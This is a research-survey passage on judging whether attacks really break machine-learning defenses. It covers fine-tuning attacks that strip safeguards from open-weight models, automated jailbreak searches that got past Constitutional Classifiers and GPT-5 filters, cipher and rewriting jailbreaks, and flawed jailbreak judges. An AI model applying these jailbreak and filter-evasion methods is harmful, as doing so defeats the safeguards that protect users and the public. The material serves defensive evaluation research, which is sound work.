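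Hossain and colleagues then built seven defenses themselves and applied each to three models. Under malicious attack, four of the seven, including SDD, had average harm scores within 0.04 of the undefended average on both chat models. SDD is meant to make harmful training ruin the model, but the attacks succeeded without exceeding the 10% limit on lost ability. Two other defenses cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9% and still ended up with average harm scores of at least 0.70.

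Some defenses worked against a much weaker attacker. When the attack lasted at most 64 steps and only 2% of its data was harmful, a tuned version of Booster cut the harm score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full LoRA attack, every model had a harm score of at least 0.82 with either of the two defenses tested, Booster and a version of TAR, whether or not the defense was tuned.

Casper and colleagues found a similar gap across the literature. Papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but tests by other teams found that even the best methods resist only several hundred training steps. Models trained on filtered data can withstand thousands of steps, but running that many may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

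## When does a successful attack count against a technique?

A successful attack counts against a technique if it does what the developers claimed attackers couldn't do, under the conditions their claim covered. Defenders often reply that an attack didn't meet this standard. They may object that the attacker had access the claim ruled out, spent unrealistic effort, got useless answers or benefited from faulty scoring. Each of these objections is sometimes right.

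### Access that the claim ruled out

Attacks that used the model's weights to recover biology knowledge after RMU unlearning refuted the claim that unlearning had removed that knowledge. They didn't refute what RMU's developers claimed, which was protection only against attackers without the weights.

With most defenses, people can argue about what the developers promised. Certified defenses leave less room for argument because they come with a mathematical proof. The best known is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analyzed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, has an ordinary classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label wins with probability $p$, no change to the image with a Euclidean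 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, it is about 2.33, so $R \approx 1.16$.

To derive the formula, suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance $d$ from the image. A noisy copy crosses the boundary if the noise moves it more than $d$ in that direction, so a copy keeps the correct label with probability $p = \Phi(d/\sigma)$, which gives $d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. An attacker has to move the image by at least $d$ to tie the vote. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, since for the same $p$ no other shape makes the correct label lose votes faster as the image moves. The result therefore holds for any classifier, however fragile it is without the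 noise. In practice the defender estimates $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

### Outside the radius

A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three color channels, which has 150,528 values. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over all of them alters each value by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one step between the usual 256 brightness levels. Darkening every value by 0.1 produces a change of length 38.8, more than 30 times the radius, though a person would see the same picture in dimmer light.

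*Breaking Certified Defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) exploits this gap with the Shadow Attack. The attack penalizes strong color shifts and sharp differences between neighboring pixels instead of limiting the length of the change, so the result looks like natural shading. It also searches for images that the classifier gets wrong on nearly all noisy copies. The vote for the wrong label is then almost unanimous, so the defense issues a large certificate for it.

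This attack does not disprove the theorem behind randomized smoothing. The certificate correctly guarantees that no small change to the altered image would change its label, but it does not guarantee that the label is correct. The attack does count against treating a large certificate as a sign that an image is safe to trust.

### Who needs a small change?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that researchers had rarely identified a real attacker who had to keep changes imperceptible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and a spammer can write any message that sells the product. If they were right, a defense against tiny changes protects against few actual attackers, and breaking it provides little evidence about security.

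Zhang and colleagues accept much of this for earlier uses of image classifiers but argue that chatbots have since given attackers a realistic reason to use such images. When people ask a chatbot whether a news photograph is real, they see the photograph too, so the attacker needs an image that looks ordinary to them but that the model misidentifies. In hundreds of attempts to make six commercial models misidentify people or classify sexual images as acceptable, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time.

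In this setting, the attacker is limited by what a viewer would notice, and no fixed radius captures that limit. Natural-looking shading could escape notice as easily as an invisible change, so a certificate for small Euclidean changes would block only some of these attacks.

### Does a high cost protect?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense worked at all, not how hard it was to break. They accept that a defense can rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, if breaking it takes more computation than current technology can deliver. A defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not meet their standard.

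The opposing view is that most attackers have little skill, money or patience, so a defense that makes attacks harder stops many of them. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, are meant to stop such attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests, in extensive human testing of a prototype. In a separate public test with rewards of up to $15,000, participants spent about 3,700 hours over seven days and found a universal jailbreak.

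Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, got past the classifiers with an automated search whose only feedback was whether the filter flagged each attempt. The search took 660,000 queries and cost $330. The same method took 800,000 queries and cost $210 against GPT-5's input filter.

Those prices leave out months of development. The researchers also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and the search triggers many flags. If half of the 660,000 queries were flagged and a company closed each account after 100 flags, an attacker would need 3,300 accounts. Davies and colleagues conclude that companies should look for suspicious patterns across many queries as well as judging each one separately. Their result shows that the filter alone can't stop a determined attacker, but it doesn't show that an ordinary user could repeat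 the attack.

### What a price tag leaves out

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated what a universal jailbreak cost in July 2026. They combined 67 known techniques at random into 1,000 jailbreaks and had an expert assemble 500 more. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

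| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

These differences matter to anyone choosing or regulating a model, and calling the models simply "breakable" would hide them. But the zeros are weaker evidence than they look. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss every one about 5% of the time, since $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be over 300,000 jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also tested only static attacks, leaving out methods that adapt to the target, including the one Davies and colleagues had used on earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models.

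Measuring the effort an attack takes has the same weakness as measuring its success rate. The result applies only to the attack that someone tried, and a better attack may need less effort. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the attack success rate and compares the result with the figure for an undefended model. If an attack on the undefended model uses 10 queries per request and succeeds 80% of the time, each success takes 12.5 queries. If a defense raises the effort to 40 queries and cuts success to 40%, each success takes 100 queries, and the defense scores 8, the ratio of 100 to 12.5. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less credit to successes that took more queries. Both measures are more informative than a success rate alone, but either would overstate the defense's strength if the attack were weak.

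Effort is also hard to measure when people do the attacking. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, one pair of challenges used the same task with and without MELON, the defense that runs an agent twice. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so a success took about 250 attempts instead of nine. With GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the rate rose from 1.9% without MELON to 2.4% with it. In another pair, the filter PromptGuard seemed to make Gemini 2.5 Flash easier to attack, with success rising from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter probably didn't help the attackers, since contestants varied widely in skill and effort, and such differences can outweigh the effect of a defense.

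The effort an attack requires protects a model least when one person can do the work for everyone. A universal jailbreak takes almost no effort to reuse until the company blocks it. Nobody can block attacks on open-weight models, and Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. Most would-be attackers then only need to download a file.

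### The jailbreak tax

An attack can also get past a model's refusal but produce a bad answer. Measuring this is difficult because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and there is usually no unrestricted version of the model to compare with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They did this with a system prompt, by fine-tuning, or by rewording math problems to be about bombs and drugs. Then they attacked the models and checked whether the answers were correct.

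They define the jailbreak tax as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without refusal training} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy without refusal training}},$$

where the accuracy of the jailbroken model counts only the questions it answered. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of the GSM8K school math problems. After PAIR, which has another language model rewrite the request, the tax reached 91%, so only about 8% of the answers were right.

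Of the eight attacks tested, countermanding the system prompt didn't reduce the model's accuracy, and neither fine-tuning nor many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced it much. This shows that the model still had its abilities and that PAIR itself made the answers worse. The drop in accuracy had no clear relation to the attack success rate, so you can't tell from a high success rate whether the answers are any good.

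The reworded math problems tested the safety training of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. PAIR and TAP got the model to answer more than 99% of them, but its accuracy dropped by up to 26%. To check that strange wording alone didn't cause the drop, Nikolić and colleagues also rewrote the problems to be about unicorns and potions and kept only those the model could solve in that form.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in larger Llama models as in smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found a large difference between Anthropic's models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%.

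The choice of attacks may explain much of this disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. The set doesn't include PAIR or TAP, which rewrite prompts in ways that can confuse a model of any size. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result, as a careful attacker would.

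Jailbreaks can still make a model less capable. The loss was larger on questions that require reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a multi-step agent task, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40%. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current filters. But Davies and colleagues' attack evaded those filters 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning by only 2%. Defenders can't assume that a jailbroken model will be less useful, and an attack's success rate doesn't prove that the model was useful, so someone has to measure its usefulness under each attack.

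### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Early jailbreak studies often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues (2024) changed this with *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their automated judge gives a refusal 0 and scores other answers by how specific and convincing they are, each from 1 to 5:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing} - 2}{8}.$$

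Many published jailbreaks turned out to be "empty", meaning that the model complied but said little of use. The judge from Souly and colleagues gives a vague answer with ratings of 2 and 3 a score of 0.375. They also noticed that jailbreak prompts lowered scores on MMLU, an early sign of the jailbreak tax. But their judge rates how convincing an answer sounds, so a wrong answer can still score well.

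Later studies found that even judges of this kind make many mistakes on attacked models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four other automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from five attacks on four open models. The judges agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than chance. Their errors inflated the measured success of some attacks more than others. Best-of-N, which samples many responses and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful, ranked strongest in one comparison but weakest after a correction for false positives. Sampling more responses gives an attack more chances to find one that the judge wrongly rates as harmful.

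The comparison with a coin flip makes the judges look a little less accurate than they are, because the researchers labeled only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged. This left out the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right. But studies report flagged responses as successes, and human labelers rejected many of the ones in this sample.

Judges can also miss real successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses with human labels. A classifier built for the HarmBench test set found 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose models, prompted to act as judges, found only 6% to 65%. Adding a refusal sentence before a harmful answer reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts. Gao didn't tune the prompts, so better ones might have helped these judges.

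Both studies suggest multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This works only if the precision comes from similar data. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of harmless responses. If a perfect defense left no harmful responses, the measured success rate would still be 16%, and the correction would lower it to 13% instead of 0%. A judge's precision falls as real successes become rarer, so researchers have to measure it again for each defense.

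Attackers that train on a score can exploit its flaws. When Nasr and colleagues let their reinforcement-learning attacker choose the phrase that StruQ should output, it learned to repeat a string many times. Language models tend to continue such repetition, so the score rose for reasons unrelated to the defense.

Judged against 600 human labels, the scoring that Timm and colleagues used counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, so the hundreds of jailbreaks they found are probably real. But it also missed 23.6% of real successes, which is another reason for caution about the zeros. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below their 75% threshold.

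### What a break has to establish

To refute a published claim, an attack has to target the defense as its developers specified it, stay within the access and limits they set, and succeed clearly more often than they claimed attacks would, with attempts counted the same way. Someone also has to check that the successes are real. An attack that meets only some of these conditions can still support a narrower conclusion.

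| What the attack lacks | What it can still show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It exceeds the stated access or limits | The defense is unsuitable where attackers have that freedom | The Shadow Attack on randomized smoothing |
| It takes more effort than the claim covers | An upper limit on what a break costs | The automated search against Constitutional Classifiers |
| It succeeds on only a few inputs | Failures exist, though the reported rate may be right | One fooled image against a claim of 75% accuracy |
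| It produces poor answers | The model stopped refusing | PAIR on math problems |
| Nobody has checked the scoring | A reason to look more closely | Best-of-N with an automated judge |

The evidence needed to refute a claim depends on the claim. A certificate covers every change within its radius, so a single confirmed counterexample would mean that the proof or the code contains a mistake, or that one of the rare sampling errors the defender allowed for has occurred. Refuting a claim about rates takes many successful attacks. Refuting the claim that a defense stops unskilled attackers requires a test with unskilled attackers, which almost none of these studies ran.

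Other attacks can also confirm a doubtful result. The attack that Geisler and colleagues ran on Circuit Breakers optimized a judge's score. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge did slightly worse than random guessing on a Llama model's responses to that attack, so some of the attack's reported successes may be false positives. But human testers also broke Circuit Breakers, as did Nasr and colleagues, and people checked the successes in both cases.

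## What does a break teach beyond the method it defeats?

A break counts against a whole family of methods if they all depend on the mechanism that the attack defeated and no variant can work without it. The image defenses that failed in 2018 because of obfuscated gradients nearly meet this standard. Early versions of adversarial training also failed, but a later one became the basis of the best defenses on the standard image benchmark, so it would have been wrong to reject the whole family because of those failures. Breaks have also produced tests that catch bad evaluations early, but defenders and reviewers haven't always used them.

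### From one method to a family

Breaking one method shows that related methods also fail only if they share a mechanism, the attack targets that mechanism rather than a detail of one version, and the attack works on every variant.

Methods that look alike may not share a mechanism. Random resizing, which an attack reduced to 0% accuracy in 2018, and randomized smoothing both alter an image at random before classifying it. But random resizing depended on the attacker not knowing the next size and position, whereas the proof for smoothing holds whatever the attacker knows. Anyone who concluded in 2018 that randomness can't protect a classifier would have ruled out smoothing, which works. Conversely, thermometer encoding and Defense-GAN look nothing alike, but both depended on denying the attacker a useful gradient.

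Researchers can test the parts of a defense separately to find out whether an attack defeats its mechanism or only a detail. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020, deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image before classifying it. The best attack reduced one version's accuracy to 13%. But the classifier inside ME-Net was somewhat robust on its own, even though it was trained only on rebuilt images and never on attacked ones. Tramèr and colleagues thought this gave the original idea some support, but they left open whether a stronger attack would remove the remaining robustness.

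The premise about variants is the hardest to establish, because new variants keep appearing. A detector that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2019 rejects an image if random noise changes the classifier's answer. A similar check had already failed against images that the classifier got wrong with very high confidence, since noise hardly affects those. Hu and colleagues therefore added a second check, which rejects an image if changing its class takes too many gradient steps. This stops the old attack, because high-confidence images lie far from the boundary between classes.

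Tramèr and colleagues started with an ordinary photograph $x$ and a high-confidence adversarial example $x'$, then mixed them:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the image passes the noise check but is too far from the boundary, and lowering $\alpha$ brings it closer. They searched for a value at which the image passed both checks, and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without the detector rejecting any images. The variant had stopped the old attack but not this new one. Tramèr and colleagues generalize this as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it.

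Breaking a series of variants can't prove that the next one will fail, but an argument about the mechanism can show that better engineering won't fix a defense. For example, even a perfect Defense-GAN would let through the adversarial digits that its own generator can produce. Zloczower and colleagues make the same kind of argument about four loss templates for open-weight models, though theirs depends on attackers being able to train for long enough without ruining the model.

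### How adversarial training came back

Early adversarial training used the one-step fast gradient sign method, and the resulting networks didn't reliably resist stronger attacks. The version that held up in 2018 differed mainly in training against a multi-step attack. The early failures therefore came from a fixable detail, the weak attack used in training.

Even the one-step version could be repaired. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter started each attack from a random point within the permitted range. If a pixel may change by at most 8 brightness levels, the old method always changes it by exactly 8. The new one might start at −6 and take a step of 10 to reach 4, and it reduces any change larger than 8 to 8. This small modification gave robustness comparable to that of multi-step training.

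*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the repair, one-step training with a random start, still collapses when the permitted change is larger. According to the paper, the random start helps because it makes the average change shorter, and a one-step attack treats the loss as a straight line, which is more accurate over short distances. With a limit of 8 and a step of 10, the change to a whole image is about 11% shorter than under the old method.

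If researchers had rejected all adversarial training because the one-step version failed, they would have abandoned the approach behind today's most robust image classifiers. Breaking a defense that relies on obfuscated gradients is stronger evidence against similar defenses, because their protection comes from making gradients hard for an attacker to use.

### SABRE and its four versions

The lessons of 2018 and 2020 were easy to find by 2024, when the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted a paper on SABRE, a defense that filters each image before classifying it. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke it by changing one line of code. He also broke the three versions that the developers released afterward.

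| Version | Problem with the gradient | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test code replaced a usable gradient with a worse one | Removed the replacement | 0% |
| 2 | A new rounding step had a gradient pointing the wrong way | Used BPDA for that step | 0% |
| 3 | Another rounding step had a gradient of zero | Ignored the rounding while searching | 0% |
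| 4 | Following the gradient made the classifier more accurate | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

The second version's rounding step was supposed to be differentiable. Its output jumped upward at some points, as rounding should, but sloped slightly downward everywhere else. An attacker who followed the slope would therefore move away from the adversarial examples. Carlini called this the most extreme gradient masking he had seen. On MNIST, where this version turned every pixel black or white, his attack succeeded 21% of the time. A 2017 paper had reported 13% for such rounding without the rest of SABRE.

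Reviewers could have caught the problem from the published results. SABRE supposedly kept about 93% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture gray. On speech recordings, its reported accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under one. GPT-4 identified both anomalies when Carlini gave it a 2019 checklist and screenshots of the paper.

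The developers replied that SABRE filters noisy inputs more strongly, so an attacked recording can come out cleaner than the original. They also said that no attack is guaranteed to find the gray pictures. In saying so they conceded the point, because they attributed the reported accuracy to the attack's failure. They had taken an "adaptive" attack to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and had left attacks designed against SABRE for future work.

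SABRE's developers could have taken a more direct warning from an earlier break. They compared SABRE with ME-Net, which processes images similarly, but didn't mention that Tramèr and colleagues had broken ME-Net. The developers told Carlini that they knew about the break and had included ME-Net only as a benchmark. Even when a break can't prove that similar defenses will fail, it is most useful as a guide to testing them. If a new defense resembles a broken one, its developers should first try the attack that broke the old one.

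SABRE's failure reveals less about image filtering in general. Carlini doesn't describe how the filter works, since his attacks didn't depend on it. He was more concerned about peer review, because experts who can't tell a defense with 90% accuracy from one with 0% on the simplest datasets will struggle to judge the defenses of real products.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a more promising defense in 2024, called "ensemble everything everywhere". It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and feeds them together to one network. Small classifiers attached to different layers each score the possible classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. CrossMax shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is zero, does the same for each class across layers, and gives each class its third-highest shifted score. This is meant to keep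 any single layer from dominating the result.

The defense deserved to be taken seriously because it did well under AutoAttack and because optimizing a blank image toward "cat" produced catlike features. Adversarially trained networks often have such interpretable gradients, and the catlike features also suggested that the optimizer wasn't getting stuck.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the attack used in the original evaluation could find adversarial examples that they knew existed. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack on the modified network. The attack found these examples only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support a claim of robustness.

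Next they replaced CrossMax with a simple average, and the attack worked much better. Either CrossMax had been providing the robustness, or it had been hiding the gradient. To find out which, they made adversarial images against the version with the average and tested them on the real defense. The table shows the accuracy that remained on 100 test images as they improved the attack, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255.

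| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Making the images without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The adversarial images transferred well, so CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradient. The retrained last layer dates from 2022, and all the other techniques were at least four years old.

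The result also weakens a common argument for a defense's robustness, that its gradients are interpretable. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues cited interpretable gradients as one reason to think their attack on another defense had found most of that defense's weaknesses. Ensemble everything everywhere, like ME-Net before it, had interpretable gradients but very little robustness. Interpretable gradients may be typical of robust networks, but they aren't enough to show that a network is robust.

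The attackers also made a mistake. Each stage of their attack measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be up to ten times the limit. Fort found the bug, and the attackers published corrected results, which appear in the table. They now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

SABRE and Ensemble Everything Everywhere show that published attacks, checklists and automated tools haven't prevented the old evaluation mistakes. We can't infer from these two cases how common bad evaluations still are, because researchers write about the defenses they break.

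### Are language-model defenses tested less well?

In their 2025 study of twelve defenses, Nasr and colleagues called adaptive testing of language-model defenses "strictly worse" than testing in adversarial machine learning had been a decade earlier.

The comparison probably overstates how well defenses were tested in the past, since almost no image defenses faced adaptive attacks as late as 2017. The complaint is more accurate if the comparison is with 2020, when nearly all of them did.

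Nasr and colleagues make a better argument by comparing image classification with computer security. Image researchers found that a program that used little compute could break defenses more effectively than any person. In computer security, the best attacks usually come from skilled people using software as an aid. Language models resemble computer security in this respect, but researchers treated them like image classifiers. A developer therefore learns less from running a standard attack program against a language-model defense than against an image defense.

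Nasr and colleagues also draw a conclusion about defenses that train language models on examples of attacks, three of which they broke. They compare these with image classifiers, where only training that optimizes new attacks as it goes has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. The parallel is plausible, but the three breaks show only that training on limited sets of attacks wasn't enough. They don't show that optimizing stronger attacks during training would work for text.

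### A team that attacked its own classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had already tried a version of this with human attackers. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to filter the output of a story-writing model. The model received three sentences of a story and wrote another, and the classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured.

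Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and the team retrained it on what they found. GPT-3 then paraphrased some of these examples to produce more. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
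|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a miss with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a miss without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Misses among 2,447 injurious continuations in a random test | 2 | 2 |

The classifier had few misses in the random test mainly because its threshold was strict. It rejected any continuation it rated more than about 0.2% likely to involve an injury, so it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Readers still rated the filtered stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones. Adversarial training made no visible difference to random failures, although two misses are too few to measure an improvement.

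Attacks were much better than random testing at finding failures. For the classifier without adversarial training, the team estimated that finding one miss by random sampling would cost about $10,000 in labeling, compared with about $8 when using the tool.

The team had hoped to build a classifier that never let an injury through, and later acknowledged that its first announcement had been too positive. One researcher spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%. The team also tested the classifier on tool-assisted attacks that it had kept out of training. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier labeled more than 99% of them harmless, though most contained injuries.

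Redwood's researchers broke one version of adversarial training for text, but they said they hadn't shown that the method can't work, because details of their setup could explain the poor result. The classifier was small, the contractors mostly submitted borderline cases, and the team updated the model only once while collecting attacks with the final tool. The researchers also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize telltale signs of the contractors' attacks.

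### Tests that outlive the attack

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned lessons from many earlier breaks into general guidelines, including the checklist that Carlini later gave to GPT-4. Besides checks like the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, they recommend that defenders try gradient-free attacks and remove parts of the defense to learn which ones matter. Running several nearly identical attacks adds little. Once a defense is finished, its developers should try as hard as they can to defeat it.

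The right test for a defense also depends on its purpose. Carlini and colleagues distinguish three purposes: protecting against real attackers, measuring a system's worst-case behavior, and measuring the gap between machines and people. A spam filter whose weights are secret may need a test that reflects what spammers can do. A self-driving car's vision system needs a worst-case test even if nobody plans to attack it, because rare failures can also occur by chance.

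On this view, a break is useful even if the defense was never important, because others can reuse the diagnosis. The retrained last layer is a good example because it tests an attack on a case where the right answer is known. Similarly, Deeb and Roger's retraining test shows whether an unlearning method removed knowledge or only hid it.

Other researchers can also misuse the attacks and tests published with a break. When Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors in 2017, they included an attacker who didn't know about the detector, to show that some detectors failed even then. Later papers cited this to justify testing only against such attackers, and Carlini and Wagner came to regret not having been clearer. SABRE's developers treated AutoAttack as an adaptive attack, although AutoAttack's inventors had recommended it only as a minimal test. To discourage such misuse, Tramèr and colleagues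 asked researchers not to use their attacks as templates.

### Do breaks of language models teach less?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warned in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress, and they retitled the 2026 version *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that image researchers had a precise problem, such as resisting changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and still haven't solved it. Language-model researchers have no comparable definition of harm and no limit on what an attacker may write.

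A loose definition of "attack" makes it harder to say what a break has defeated. If any prompt that leads to harmful text counts, then so does asking a model to repeat a harmful passage, which reveals no new weakness. The measurement of a defense can also be circular. If a defense filters answers with the same model that judges the experiment, it will get a perfect score even when harmful answers get through, because the judge misses the same ones.

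Companies change commercial systems without notice and combine several safeguards in them, so an outside researcher may be unable to repeat an attack a month later or find out which safeguard failed. The researcher then can't check whether the attack defeated a mechanism that other systems share.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their view. Some researchers think the field looks less orderly because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see hardly any improvement against the best ones. Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, while a classifier has to recognize a cat in some pictures and not in others. But an attacker can split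 a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what the chatbot should never answer.

They propose that each attack paper state which of two purposes it serves. An attack on a deployed system can be worth publishing even if nobody can define the harm exactly, as long as the danger is clear and immediate. Work meant to advance scientific understanding should use smaller problems with precise definitions. Deeb and Roger's experiments fit the second purpose well, because using separate facts with known answers let them measure something a general test of harmfulness would have missed.

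### Should researchers publish more attacks?

Rando makes a narrower complaint in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025). He thinks jailbreak research has become a contest like the one around ImageNet, where teams competed for the best score on the same collection of photographs. Most new jailbreak papers seem alike to him, and he advises researchers not to write another without a very good reason, such as a new kind of vulnerability. He acknowledges that people judge the importance of their own work badly, so reviewers would have to help enforce this standard.

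Researchers learn little from another prompt that defeats an already broken model, but they can learn a lot from a simple attack on a defense that people still trust, even if the attack contains no new idea. For example, the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" used known techniques, but it corrected a claim that, if true, would have amounted to a new approach to robustness.

Published attacks can also help people who want to misuse a model. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own automated attacks, but argue that secrecy would be more dangerous, because companies would deploy defenses that only appear to work. Rando and colleagues likewise warn that keeping researchers from examining a system can lead to serious breaches later. Neither group measures how much publication helps attackers or how often it stops companies from deploying ineffective defenses.

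The balance also depends on whether anyone can still fix the system. A company can patch a hosted chatbot but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Even then, a published attack can warn developers who haven't yet released their models.
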